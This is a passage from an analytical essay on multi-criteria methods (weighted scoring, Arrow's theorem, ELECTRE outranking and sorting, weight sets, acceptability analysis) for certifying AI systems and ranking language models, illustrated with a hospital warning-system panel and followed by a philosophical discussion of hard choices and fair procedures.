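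Adding up straight-line values lets a high score on one requirement compensate for a low score on another, and it can make balanced versions lose whatever the weights. An assessor can test for the second fault by using standard optimisation software to check whether any undominated version loses under all weights. If one does, its low rank is not evidence of the panel's priorities.

### Arithmetic on grades

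Panels often grade criteria that are hard to measure. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives interpretability as an example and notes that averaging requires meaningful differences between scores, which grades don't provide. "Good" is better than "fair", but nobody has established that the difference between them equals the difference between "good" and "excellent".

Suppose a panel grades A and C and gives each requirement equal weight:

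| Version | Safety | Fairness | Privacy | Transparency | Total if grades count 1, 2, 3, 4 | Total if grades count 1, 2, 4, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Excellent | Fair | Fair | Poor | 9 | 13 |
| C | Fair | Fair | Good | Good | 10 | 12 |

Both numberings keep the grades in the right order, but C wins under the first and A wins under the second. An assessor should try several numberings whenever someone has added up grades. If the winner changes, the panel can go back to the measurements or, where none exist, decide how much each step between grades is worth. Deciding what the steps are worth requires the same kind of judgment as setting a swing weight.

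The UK government's guidance warns against confusing MCDA with "simple scoring and weighting". It says such scoring lacks transparency and objectivity, cannot fully examine trade-offs, and does not comply with the Green Book, the Treasury's rules for appraising public spending.

Risk matrices, which combine a grade for probability with a grade for severity, have similar problems. Suppose an assessor calls a leak likely if its chance in a year is above 50%, and severe if it would expose more than 50 records. The assessor then rates a leak red if it is both, yellow if it is only one, and green if it is neither.

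| Leak | Chance in a year | Records exposed | Records exposed per year on average | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60 | 36 | Red |
| 2 | 45% | 95 | 43 | Yellow |
| 3 | 60% | 15 | 9 | Yellow |
| 4 | 15% | 60 | 9 | Yellow |
| 5 | 40% | 35 | 14 | Green |

Leak 2 exposes more records on average than leak 1 but gets a milder colour. Leak 5 is green although it is worse on average than leaks 3 and 4. Among leaks 3, 4 and 5, the more severe leaks are less likely, which is a common pattern. The risk analyst Cox showed that when risks follow this pattern, a matrix can do worse than ranking them at random, as the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains. A random ranking would put leak 5 above leak 3 half the time, while this matrix never does.

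Careless colouring also makes risk matrices misleading. JPT's *Risk management*, an article on the oil and gas industry, reports that most of the papers reviewed had coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than yellow ones. Consistent colours and narrower bands reduce the errors, but any matrix will still put unlike risks in the same cell. An assessor comparing leaks who has the probability and number of records for each should multiply the two and ignore the colours.

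### What Arrow's theorem implies

A panel that distrusts numbers might use only the order of the versions on each criterion. It would then need no exchange rates. The simplest method is a vote in which each criterion counts once. Take safety, fairness and privacy, and versions A, C and D:

- C beats A on fairness and privacy.
- A beats D on safety and privacy.
- D beats C on safety and fairness.

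Whichever version the panel picks, two of the three criteria rank another version above it. Averaging each version's ranks avoids such cycles, and on these criteria the three versions tie, since each comes first once, second once and third once. But if the panel adds E to the list, C moves ahead of both A and D, although the only new information about C is that it ranks above E on all three criteria.

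Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that such difficulties are unavoidable. Gordienko and colleagues state the theorem for criteria. With at least three options and two criteria, no method of turning the rankings on each criterion into an overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

1. It works for every possible combination of rankings.
2. The overall ranking covers all the options and has no cycles.
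3. If every criterion puts one option above another, so does the overall ranking.
4. The overall order of two options depends only on how the criteria order those two.
5. No single criterion decides every comparison on which it has a preference.

Majority voting can break the second condition, and averaging ranks breaks the fourth. A strict priority order with safety first breaks the fifth.

The theorem assumes that the method can use only rankings, so the method cannot consider whether A's lead on safety is larger than C's lead on privacy. Measuring each criterion precisely doesn't help if nothing relates one criterion's unit to another's. The overall ranking must then stay the same if someone rescales a single column. Rescaling can turn A's 4 missed emergencies and C's 7 into 0 and 1, or into 0 and 1,000. When the panel compares just those two versions, it can therefore use only their order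 on each criterion, not the size of the difference, and the theorem applies again.

Exchange rates avoid this result because they make differences comparable across criteria. Arrow's theorem shows that a panel has to give up one of the five conditions if it refuses to compare the size of a safety gain with the size of a privacy loss. It doesn't prove that a panel cannot rank A and C.

Gordienko and colleagues suggest dropping the requirement that a method handle every possible combination of rankings, since real criteria don't produce them all. Suppose the versions can be ordered so that each criterion ranks one version highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. For example, the versions might be ordered by model size, with different criteria giving their best results at different sizes. If the number of criteria is odd, majority voting then produces a ranking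 without cycles. They recommend checking for this and similar patterns before combining the rankings.

The check is useful, but a coherent ranking can still be bad. If each of the hospital's four criteria gets one vote, C beats A by three votes to one. The margin would be the same if C missed 700 emergencies per 1,000 patients, because the vote count doesn't reflect how much better one version is than the other on each criterion.

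### The same faults in rankings of AI models

Leaderboards rank AI models by combining their results on several benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Many leaderboards take a plain average, which is still a weighted total, although nobody has defended the weights. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, observe that averaging implicitly treats every test item as equally valuable.

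Balduzzi and colleagues, in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), illustrate double counting with three invented agents:

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average | Average after a near-copy of task 3 joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 86 | 84 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 84 | 88 |

The near-copy moves agent C from last place to first. Agent B, the balanced option, cannot come first under any weighting of the original three tasks, because a mixture of 60% of agent A's scores and 40% of agent C's equals or beats agent B's score on every task.

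Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, found double counting in the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged 4,576 models' scores on six benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. By their measure, the six benchmarks provided about as much independent information as two. When they removed MMLU-Pro, the leading model fell to fourth place and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places.

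The leader changed under 38% of 10,000 random sets of weights, and 23 different models reached the top. It still changed in 12% of cases when the weights were close to equal. The original leader ranked 441st in mathematics, so a user who wanted a model for mathematics would have learned little from its overall position.

*ReLE* (2026) reports similar instability in a comparison of 304 models. Giving more weight to general, professional or reasoning skills moved models by 11.4 places on average, substantially more than on traditional benchmarks. Some movement is inevitable whenever a ranking combines several abilities, as the paper acknowledges. Users need to know whether the differences between the leading models hold when the weights change.

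Changing the scale of a benchmark has the same effect as changing its weight. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, simulated this by replacing some correct answers in a test with random ones. This pulls every model's score towards chance and shrinks the differences between models, but preserves their order on that test. They searched for the combination of these changes that would most disturb each leaderboard. On an earlier version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, even with at least half the answers in each test intact, a model could move by about 45 places among the top 100.

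Some leaderboards combine test results using only rankings. A common score is the mean win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, averaged over all the tests. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) notes that this score removes the influence of scales and outliers. But a model's score also depends on how the other models perform. If one developer trains a model specially for a test, a rival's win rate can fall even though the rival performs as before.

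Zhang and Hardt added weaker models to eleven rankings based on win rates. In over half of the rankings, this could move one of the top models by at least half the number of places in the top group. Gordienko and colleagues found the same weakness when they combined accuracy, speed and output length on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. On the history test, adding the less accurate but fairly fast Llama-2 moved Claude-3-Opus from third place to fifth. Adding a model changed the order of the existing models in 44 of the 57 subjects.

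Majority voting doesn't have that weakness, but it can produce cycles. Gordienko and colleagues found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4. The same can happen with newer models. Cycles were rare overall, since voting gave a consistent ranking in 94% of the cases they tested. Rankings were consistent in 100% of cases with three measures of accuracy, but in 81% with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency.

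Conflicting criteria make an overall ranking less reliable. Zhang and Hardt found that the more a leaderboard's tests disagreed, the more easily irrelevant changes altered its ranking. Sha and Zhao prove that if two scores have a correlation of r, no weighted total of them can have a correlation above √((1 + r)/2) with both. Among 188 well-known models, one mathematics benchmark and one reasoning benchmark had a correlation of −0.64, so the limit was 0.42. A certifier's criteria are assumed to conflict, at least among the versions of the system that nobody has ruled out, so a single score will often be a poor guide to the results on each criterion.

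*Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), a benchmark of how far language models change their manner of writing when prompted, shows a better way to publish a ranking. Its makers set the constants in its composite score by judgment, so they recalculated the ranking under other rules. The same four models stayed at the top and the same two at the bottom, but they call the order within the top three "an artefact of the weights". A certification panel could likewise report that E does not rank first among the hospital's software options under any weights, and that, if the other weights keep their proportions to one another, A ranks above C only when the weight on safety is above 0.39.

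## Methods that work without exact weights or full compensation

The panel doesn't need to settle the right weight for safety to say that E never ranks first. Two families of methods extend this reasoning. Outranking methods drop the weighted total and test whether enough criteria support the claim that one version is at least as good as another. Methods based on weight sets keep the total but calculate it for every reasonable weighting. Either approach can leave A and C unranked, whereas exact weights always produce a ranking or a tie. The panel still has to choose some numbers for both approaches, such as how much support is enough in an outranking method.

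### Outranking

The French researcher Bernard Roy published the first outranking method in the 1960s, and the family that grew from it goes by the name ELECTRE. Roy (1991), in *The outranking approach and the foundations of electre methods*, says that one option outranks another when their results give a sufficiently strong argument that the first is at least as good overall. The claim has to pass two tests:

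- **Concordance:** the criteria on which the first option is at least as good must carry enough weight between them. The required share is the cut level. It must exceed one half, and Roy considers 0.6 to 0.8 natural in practice.
- **Discordance:** the second option must not be ahead on any criterion by more than a set amount, the veto threshold.

In symbols, with s for the cut level and v for a criterion's veto threshold:

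c(x, y) = sum of the weights of the criteria on which x is at least as good as y

x outranks y if c(x, y) ≥ s and y is nowhere ahead of x by more than v

Roy likens a criterion's weight to the number of representatives who would vote for its point of view. Such a weight doesn't depend on the range of results, so the panel needn't revise it when the scale for missed emergencies changes from 4–8 to 0–40. Swing weights do depend on that range, so the panel can't reuse them here. Suppose it chooses new weights and happens to arrive at the same figures (0.48 for safety, 0.20 for fairness, and 0.16 each for privacy and transparency), with a cut level of 0.6 and, for now, no vetoes.

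| Claim | Criteria in support | Concordance | Outranks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is at least as good as C | Safety | 0.48 | No |
| C is at least as good as A | Fairness, privacy, transparency | 0.52 | No |
| A is at least as good as D | Safety, privacy | 0.64 | Yes |
| D is at least as good as A | Fairness, transparency | 0.36 | No |
| D is at least as good as C | Safety, fairness | 0.68 | Yes |
| C is at least as good as D | Privacy, transparency | 0.32 | No |

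Neither A nor C outranks the other, so the method classes them as incomparable. If each outranked the other, the method would class them as indifferent, meaning equally good for the purpose.

A outranks D and D outranks C, yet A does not outrank C, so the relation is not transitive. Figueira, Greco and colleagues (2010) defend this in *Electre Methods* by pointing out that majority voting can produce the same pattern. But "better than" is usually taken to be transitive, so a panel that concluded from the table that A is better than D, and D better than C, would also have to conclude that A is better than C. Roy himself warns against reading a one-way outranking as strict preference without further precautions.

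The panel might be uneasy about D because of its leak. Suppose it adds a veto for privacy differences above 5 points. The attacker gains 9 points against D and 3 against C, a difference of 6, so D can no longer outrank C however well it does elsewhere. D and C become incomparable, and the intransitivity disappears, though other versions could bring it back.

A veto like this treats a difference of 5.1 points quite differently from one of 5. In ELECTRE III, a later variant, the objection grows gradually instead. Discordance, d, rises from 0 to 1 as the difference goes from a lower threshold to the veto threshold. Wherever d is greater than the concordance c, the method reduces the support for the claim:

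Credibility = c × (1 − d)/(1 − c)

With thresholds of 2 and 7 points, D's 6-point disadvantage on privacy gives a d of 0.8. The credibility of D over C is then 0.68 × 0.2/0.32, or about 0.43, which is below the cut level.

### Leads that count too little or too much

Concordance depends on which version is ahead, not by how much. This prevents the kind of compensation that let D's other results make up for its leak, but it can also hide large improvements. If the developer improved A until it missed no emergencies, A's support against C would still be 0.48. The method would still classify the two as incomparable, although C would miss 70 more emergencies per 10,000 patients.

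That is hard to accept on a hospital ward. Figueira and colleagues describe a remedy that multiplies a criterion's weight when one option's lead on it is very large. If the panel multiplied the safety weight by 1.7 for leads of more than 5 emergencies per 1,000, the perfected A would have a support of 0.61 and outrank C. The remedy brings back some compensation, because a large gain on one criterion then counts for more against losses on the others.

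Tiny leads, by contrast, count too much. C's gap between patient groups is only 1 point narrower than A's, but C still gets the full 0.20 for fairness. Roy recommends an indifference threshold, a difference too small to count, and suggests basing it on how imprecise the measurements are. In a test on 10,000 patients, the panel could not reliably tell a gap of 5 points from one of 8, so a threshold of 1 point is modest.

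With that threshold, A counts as at least as good as C on fairness. A's support rises to 0.68, C's stays at 0.52, and A outranks C. The two versions were "incomparable" only because the panel had set the threshold at zero, and Roy notes that a less arbitrary value is often easy to find. An assessor who gets a result of "incomparable" from this method should check the thresholds before drawing conclusions about the versions.

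### Sorting versions into pass and fail

A certifier has to decide whether a system is good enough, which may not require ranking it against others. *A user-oriented implementation of the ELECTRE-TRI method integrating preference elicitation support* (Mousseau, Slowinski and Zielniewicz, 2000) distinguishes relative judgments, which compare options with each other, from absolute judgments, which compare each option with a norm. ELECTRE TRI makes absolute judgments. The panel defines the boundary between two classes with a profile, which lists one result for each criterion, and the method compares each version with that profile.

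Suppose the panel wants a higher grade than a bare pass. It sets the profile at 5 missed emergencies per 1,000 patients, a gap of 5 points, an attacker's gain of 4 points and 60% of alerts explained. It keeps the cut level of 0.6 and applies the method to the three versions that met its minimum levels.

| Version | Support for version over profile | Support for profile over version | Pessimistic rule | Optimistic rule |
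|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.68 | 0.52 | Pass | Pass |
| C | 0.52 | 0.48 | Fail | Pass |
| E | 0.52 | 0.84 | Fail | Fail |

Under the pessimistic rule, a version passes only if it outranks the profile. Under the optimistic rule, it fails only if the profile outranks it and it does not outrank the profile. C is incomparable with the profile, and *On the relations between ELECTRE TRI-B and ELECTRE TRI-C* (Bouyssou and Marchant, 2014) explains that the two rules put such options in different classes. The pessimistic rule suits certification better because conformity depends on the developer demonstrating that the system meets the requirements. If nobody can show that C is at least as good as the profile, the developer has not demonstrated this.

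At a cut level of 1, a version must reach the profile on every criterion, so the profile works like a set of minimum levels. A lower cut level can let a version pass despite missing the profile on some criteria. If the panel used its original minimum levels as the profile but lowered the cut level to 0.6, B and D would pass too, with 0.80 and 0.84. It could then add vetoes to reject versions that miss the profile by too much on a criterion. For example, a veto on any shortfall of more than 1 point in fairness or privacy would reject B, which exceeds the fairness limit by 2 points, but not D, which exceeds the privacy limit by 1.

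All these settings can make it hard to see what a developer has to achieve, but Bouyssou, Marchant and Pirlot (2020) prove in *A theoretical look at Electre Tri-nB and related sorting models* that any pessimistic model of this kind with two classes is equivalent to a list of minimally acceptable results. An option passes if it matches or beats at least one entry on the list on every criterion. The list can be long. In their example, which has two profiles and three criteria marked from 0 to 10, it has 12 entries if the marks are in half-points and 192 if they are in tenths.

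The list for the hospital's higher grade fits in one sentence. Without vetoes, a version passes under the pessimistic rule if it misses at most 5 emergencies per 1,000 patients and reaches the profile on at least one other criterion. The panel can debate that sentence much more easily than a weight of 0.48. It also shows, as the weights don't, that 5 missed emergencies per 1,000 has become an absolute limit, so C can't earn the grade however much the developer improves its fairness, privacy and transparency.

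Sorting has two further advantages over ranking. First, a version's class doesn't depend on which other versions the developer submits, so adding a decoy can't change it. Figueira and colleagues acknowledge that ELECTRE ranking methods lack this protection. Second, intransitive comparisons cause fewer problems, as Bouyssou and Marchant point out, because sorting compares each version only with chosen profiles and never relies on a chain of comparisons between versions.

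If the panel still finds the weights hard to set, it can use software by Mousseau and colleagues that infers them from examples. The members sort some real or invented versions into pass and fail, and the program finds the weights and cut level that best reproduce their answers. Experiments suggest that twice as many examples as criteria are enough when the other settings are fixed, which would mean eight examples for the hospital.

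The program also flags answers it cannot reproduce and prompts the members to reconsider them. Figueira and colleagues caution that these answers may not be mistakes. Unless the members have passed a version and failed one that dominates it, the model may just be too simple to represent their judgments.

### Weight sets

Wang observes that neither weighted totals nor Pareto frontiers can identify a hard comparison. Weighted totals always rank one option above another or make them equal. A frontier doesn't show which of its options are equally good, which are hard to compare, and which are easy to rank. For example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake could both be on the same frontier, even though they are easy to rank.

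Instead of setting exact weights, a panel can state only what it can defend, for instance that safety deserves at least half the weight, and keep the set of all weightings that fit. In *Preference Programming*, Salo and Hämäläinen count one option as better than another if its total is at least as high under every weighting in the set and higher under at least one. This is ordinary scoring if the set contains a single weighting, and little more than dominance if it contains every possible one.

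Suppose the members judge the swings over the wider fixed ranges used earlier, where missed emergencies run from 0 to 40 per 1,000 patients. They agree only that safety's weight should be between 0.5 and 0.8, with the other three weights in the same proportions as before.

| Safety weight | Total for A | Total for C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.799 | 0.842 |
| About 0.68 | 0.836 | 0.836 |
| 0.8 | 0.860 | 0.832 |

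C is ahead at one end of the weight set and A at the other, so neither is better. Cutting A's misses from 4 to 3.9 raises its total by at most 0.002, which leaves C ahead at 0.5. This is the result that the small-improvement argument predicts for a hard comparison. Unlike outranking, the weight set responds to a large improvement. A would beat C under every weighting in the set if it missed only 0.5 emergencies per 1,000, and would lose to C under all of them if it missed 5.5.

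The panel has to compare the versions' totals under each weighting, not just their ranges. A's totals run from 0.799 to 0.860 and the improved A's from 0.800 to 0.862. These ranges overlap almost completely, but the improved version has the higher total under every weighting because it dominates A.

Philosophers could explain the same calculation in several ways:

- **Vagueness:** each weighting is one way of making "acceptable" precise. A comparison is definitely true only if it holds on all of them, an approach called supervaluationism.
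- **Permissible preferences:** each weighting represents a preference that a reasonable person may have, so A and C are on a par in Rabinowicz's sense.
- **Ignorance:** one weighting is correct, and the panel doesn't know which.

Salo and Hämäläinen, more practically, call the panel's information "incomplete" because further questions could, in principle, narrow the set of weightings until the versions can be ranked. This is reasonable if the members have run out of time. But if they have thought hard and still find every weighting from 0.5 to 0.8 defensible, more questions may only pressure them into giving an answer.

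de Fine Licht (2025), in *Resolving value conflicts in public AI governance*, applies the supervaluationist approach to AI systems for public bodies. Officials first remove dominated systems, then any system that does worse than another on all plausible readings of terms such as "fairness" and "transparency". What they have left are maximal options, meaning options than which no available option is better. A and C are both maximal here. De Fine Licht accepts that several systems will often survive, and that elimination alone cannot justify a high-stakes choice among them.

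Analysts have proposed rules for narrowing the choice further, but they lead to different choices. One rule picks the version with the highest possible total, which is A, at 0.860 against 0.842 for C. Another picks the version with the best worst case, which is C, at 0.832 against 0.799 for A. A third minimises the most the panel could lose by choosing wrongly, and it also picks C, at 0.028 against 0.043 for A. Salo and Hämäläinen warn that members may defend whichever rule favours their own candidate, and suggest that a group could agree on the rules before anyone states a preference.

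### What the percentages in acceptability analysis mean

Another approach is to measure how much of the set of possible weights favours each option. *SMAA* (Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen, 1998) introduced stochastic multiobjective acceptability analysis, a method for group decisions that does not require members to state their preferences. A computer draws many weightings at random and records which option comes first under each. An option's acceptability index is its share of first places. *SMAA-2* counts every rank, which distinguishes an option that usually comes second from one that usually comes last.

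If the computer draws the safety weight evenly between 0.5 and 0.8, C beats A in 61% of draws. The average safety weight is 0.74 in the draws that favour A and 0.59 in those that favour C. These averages show members what they would typically have to believe to support either version. The analysis also gives a confidence factor, which reflects how far uncertain measurements affect the result.

The 61% is the share of weightings under which C is better. It is also the probability that C is better only if the computer draws each weighting in proportion to how likely that weighting is to be correct. It does not mean that 61% of patients or panel members would choose C, since nobody has asked them.

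The figure also depends on which quantity the computer draws evenly. Over this weight set, one missed emergency per 1,000 patients is worth between about 4 and 16 points of attacker's gain, and A is ahead whenever it is worth more than 8.7. If the computer draws this exchange rate evenly instead of the safety weight, A wins in 62% of draws rather than a minority, even though the weight set and the versions are unchanged.

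*SMAA (Stochastic Multi-attribute Acceptability Analysis)*, from the European medicines research project IMI PROTECT, reports tests of the method in case studies of the drugs rimonabant, telithromycin and warfarin. It describes the results as simple to interpret in terms of ranked probabilities. That simplicity is risky in certification because a hospital that reads "61%" on a certificate will probably take it as evidence about the software.

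Figueira and colleagues describe a version for ELECTRE TRI that reports the share of settings placing an option in each class. For example, A's support against the profile for the higher grade was 0.68, so if the computer draws the cut level uniformly between 0.6 and 0.8, A passes in 40% of draws. This percentage measures how much the result depends on a choice the panel has not made, and does not measure A's safety.

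### Two meanings of "incomparable"

For Chang, two options are incomparable when no positive relation holds between them. Roy uses the word when a decision-maker hesitates between preferring one option and preferring the other. The possible sources of hesitation he lists include half-held beliefs, a vaguely defined decision-maker, an analyst who doesn't know how the decision-maker compares the two options, and imprecise data. Philosophers would count some of these as ignorance or vagueness, and better data could remove the imprecision.

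The methods also respond differently when A improves:

| Method | A misses 4 per 1,000 | A misses 3.9 | A misses none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outranking, without thresholds or vetoes | Incomparable with C | Incomparable with C | Incomparable with C |
| Weight set, safety from 0.5 to 0.8 | Neither better | Neither better | A better |
| Acceptability analysis, safety weight drawn evenly | A first in 39% of draws | A first in 42% | A first in 100% |

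The first row doesn't fit parity. Without thresholds, C outranks a version of A with 7 misses, but reducing A's misses to 6.9 removes all of C's support from safety and makes the two incomparable. Chang accepts that the chaining argument for parity fails when people compare options by a rule like this. The outranking verdict on A and C means only that neither claim has enough support under the panel's settings, and it doesn't show why.

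The weight set fits the philosophical debate better, but it can't settle the debate, because vagueness, permissible preferences and ignorance all produce the same table. Even someone who agrees with Raz that A and C are truly incomparable could use the set to summarize the rationally permissible trade-offs.

### Whether the new settings are less arbitrary

Figueira and colleagues say that the analyst and the decision-maker construct the weights and veto thresholds in outranking methods together, and that these have no "true value" in anyone's mind. Roy writes that no method can eliminate "margins of arbitrariness", so he recommends starting with middle values, then trying combinations of extreme ones to see which conclusions still hold. Dias and Clímaco build this approach into ELECTRE by replacing exact values with a set of acceptable combinations.

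By that test, the outranking weights do fairly well. With a cut level of 0.60 and the other weights kept in proportion, any safety weight from 0.43 to 0.59 gives the same results as 0.48, because only the combinations of criteria that reach the cut level matter. The results are more sensitive to the cut level itself. A stops outranking D if the panel raises it from 0.60 to 0.65, and D stops outranking C at 0.70, though Roy's usual range runs to 0.80. A banking example from Mousseau and colleagues uses 0.86. At that level, all four of the hospital's criteria would have to support an outranking, since leaving out even the lightest, which has a weight of 0.16, would reduce the total to 0.84.

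Vetoes are easier to defend in one respect, because the panel can discuss a veto on privacy without saying how many missed emergencies are as bad as one leak. But raising the veto threshold from 5 points to 6 lets D outrank C again, so the members would need a reason for choosing 5. An indifference threshold is the least arbitrary of these settings, provided the panel bases it on measurement error.

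Salo and Hämäläinen note that the limits of a weight set are themselves precise numbers, so a safety weight of 0.80 counts as reasonable and one of 0.81 does not. A member who wanted C to win could argue for an upper limit of 0.65. But a small error in a limit matters less often than a small error in an exact weight. The panel could lower the upper limit from 0.80 to 0.70, or raise the lower one from 0.50 to 0.65, and A and C would still be unranked. With an exact weight, the members would have to put safety above or below 0.68, and that choice alone would decide between the two versions.

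## Choosing when neither option is better

Versions A and C both meet the panel's minimum levels. If the members find neither version better, they can approve both and leave the choice to the developer, or to hospitals if the developer sells both. The developer may prefer A because it costs less to build, but that does little harm, since the panel has found that C is not better overall. If the developer submits only A, the panel still doesn't need to rank the two. It needs to know that no feasible version is better than A, and it has already found that C is not better.

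The decision is harder when the alternative to a new system is current practice. Rejecting the system keeps that practice in place, and approving the system may end it.

### A system neither better nor worse than present practice

The wards currently use paper charts. Suppose these have the same gap between patient groups as version A, and clinicians can state the reason for 95% of the alerts they raise from the charts.

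| Practice | Missed emergencies per 1,000 patients | Gap between groups (points) | Attacker's gain (points) | Alerts explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper charts | 8 | 5 | 0 | 95% |
| Version A | 4 | 5 | 6 | 45% |

On the wide fixed ranges used earlier, the charts score higher than A if safety has a weight of 0.5 but lower if it has a weight of 0.8. The panel considers both weights reasonable, so it finds neither practice better. A meets every minimum level, but the medical device rules also require its benefits to justify its risks. The panel must therefore decide whether catching 40 more emergencies per 10,000 patients justifies a privacy risk that the charts don't create and alerts that staff often can't explain.

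One argument for approval is that a certificate lets hospitals buy A without obliging them to. A hospital that cares more about privacy can keep its charts, whereas if certification is refused, no hospital can choose A. Refusal also leads to deaths if staff keep missing emergencies that A would have caught. Nobody ever required the charts to pass a test.

However, the developer has the burden of proof. If A must be better than present practice, showing that it is not worse is not enough. The people at risk may also differ from those who benefit. The attacker gains information about patients whose records the developer used for training, and many of them will never be treated on a ward that uses the software.

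A cautious member may argue that the charts' faults are familiar while A's may not be, or that staff who stop using charts will lose the skill. These are reasons to think A is worse, so members who accept them should add them to the list of considerations and compare again. The comparison may then be easy.

If the comparison is still hard, whether A passes depends on the wording of the requirement. A passes if it must be "no worse than present practice" and fails if it must be "better". The panel should settle the wording before it sees a product. If it chooses "no worse", it should keep the charts' results on file, because a series of replacements that each look no worse than the last could end with something worse than the charts.

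Approval with conditions can be better than outright approval or refusal if the conditions change the comparison. Suppose the developer must run A on its own servers and block outsiders from querying it, which cuts the attacker's gain to 2 points. Nurses must also keep using the charts for the first year, which gives the ward two chances to notice each emergency. A and the charts together may then be clearly better than the charts alone.

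Other conditions only postpone the decision. A one-year certificate is useful if the year will show how staff respond to alerts they can't explain. It is much less useful if the members already know how A performs but can't decide how much privacy matters, since they will face the same question a year later. Withdrawing the certificate also can't undo a leak, so a trial period suits harms that stop when the hospital stops using the software.

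### Taking any maximal option, or tossing a coin

Sometimes one body has to pick a single version. For example, a regional health authority might both assess warning systems and buy one for all its hospitals. If it finds neither A nor C better, it needs some other basis for choosing.

According to de Fine Licht, the economist Amartya Sen held that choosing an option is rational as long as no alternative is better. Sen's term for such an option is "maximal", and A and C both qualify. An optimal option would have to be at least as good as every other, and neither A nor C is. An authority that insisted on an optimal version would therefore buy nothing, even if both A and C were better than what it already had. A finite list always has at least one maximal option, provided the "better than" comparisons never form a circle.

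Sen's rule permits both versions, so the authority still has to choose between them. It could toss a coin, which is quick and cheap, and which developers can't influence by lobbying. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, objects that in hard choices, meaning choices between options on a par, "it is never intrinsically permissible to flip a coin". "Intrinsically" here means on the basis of how the options relate to each other, so a shortage of time could still justify a toss. Chang also allows a toss when the difficulty is uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness.

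The prohibition is hard to apply because the panel's test can't distinguish parity from incomparability or from a ranking that nobody can discover, so the authority can't know that it covers A and C. Wang also rejects the prohibition for minor cases. Someone who can't rank a holiday in Lisbon against one in Barcelona may pick arbitrarily. A coin toss seems wrong for Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. Choosing a warning system for a whole region is more like the student's choice.

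Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023), in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, are more sympathetic to picking. They suggest that a robot facing a hard choice might treat all the options as good enough and pick one. But the philosophers Anders Herlitz and Karim Sadek, whose view de Fine Licht adopts, object that arbitrary selection ignores real disagreements and gives the people affected no justification they could accept.

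If the coin picks A and a former patient learns that an attacker has identified their record, the authority can explain why A was on the shortlist but not why it chose A over C. If no further reason favored either option, a committee that had debated for a month might have no better explanation. Debate should still come first because it can uncover overlooked reasons, and a coin toss is easier to defend after a serious debate. The authority could also install A on a randomly chosen half of its wards and C on the rest, then compare how staff respond.

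### Whether a certifier may commit

Chang's own answer to hard choices is commitment. *Hard Choices* distinguishes given reasons, which come from facts outside a person's will, from will-based reasons, which a person creates by committing to some feature of an option. Someone torn between law and philosophy may commit to a life of intellectual excitement, which gives them more reason to become a philosopher. The alternative is to drift, or choose an option without committing to it.

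Goodman (2021) warns in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* that drifting is dangerous when the ethical stakes are high, and cites Hannah Arendt on people who went along with the Nazis without conviction. The comparison is extreme, but a certifier can also drift, for example by approving whichever version the developer submits.

A panel could avoid drifting by declaring its commitment to software that clinicians understand, and then choosing C. But patients would have to live with that commitment. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, Chang compares AI systems that settle hard choices for people to well-meaning parents who decide what their child should become. The parents' choice need not be bad, but a child who always follows it gives up some agency. A certifier who commits on behalf of patients is in much the same position.

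Patients on a ward can't each choose their own warning system, however, so somebody has to choose for all of them. Groups can make commitments. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, reports that Chang's research team wants recruitment software to flag hard choices so that a hiring committee can decide which values matter most. A hiring committee has the standing to decide this for its firm, but it is less clear that a certifier has the standing to decide it for patients.

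Laitinen and Sahlgren raise a similar doubt about robot designers. Only the chairperson has the authority to run a meeting, and nobody can make the meeting's decision in advance. Someone who builds a faulty voting machine has power over an election but lacks the voters' authority. A private certifier that a developer hires to check requirements set by others seems closer to the machine's builder than to the chairperson. It can commit to testing explanations more thoroughly, but that commitment gives patients no new reason to prefer C.

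A certifier's commitment would also be unfair to developers if the panel announced only after A's submission that it stood for clear alerts, because A would then fail a requirement that nobody had published. If the panel announced the commitment beforehand and applied it to everyone, it would be adding a requirement to the standard, which only a body with the authority to set standards should do. A certifier therefore shouldn't make commitments of Chang's kind unless its mandate allows it to. The regional authority has a better claim to make them, as long as it answers to the public it serves.

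Laitinen and Sahlgren point out that committing to one option creates new hard cases when the other improves. Suppose the authority commits to clear alerts and chooses C, and the developer then improves A so that it misses only 2 emergencies per 1,000 patients. The commitment counts in favour of C, but nobody has said by how much, so the authority may again be unable to choose.

### Fair procedures

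Herlitz and Sadek propose that the people affected first deliberate and then vote. Deliberation brings out reasons for each option, and the vote decides when those reasons don't settle the choice. De Fine Licht connects this with John Rawls's idea of pure procedural justice, according to which an outcome is just because a fair procedure produced it.

De Fine Licht combines conditions from several theories of fair procedure. The first two come partly from Norman Daniels and James Sabin's work on sharing scarce medical resources.

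- **Publicity:** the decision-makers publish the decision and their reasons.
- **Relevance:** they rely on evidence and reasons that everyone involved has grounds to accept, so a developer's profit would not count.
- **Inclusion:** everyone affected can take part, including groups that others usually leave out.
- **Fair cooperation:** participants treat each other with respect, and people new to AI get help in understanding it.
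- **Appeal and revision:** people can challenge the decision, and new evidence can change it.
- **Enforcement:** an oversight body checks that the other conditions hold.

A coin toss between acceptable options is also a fair procedure, so fairness alone is no reason to prefer deliberation. But deliberation lets people who lose the vote see which reasons convinced the others, and appeal if those reasons turn out to be false.

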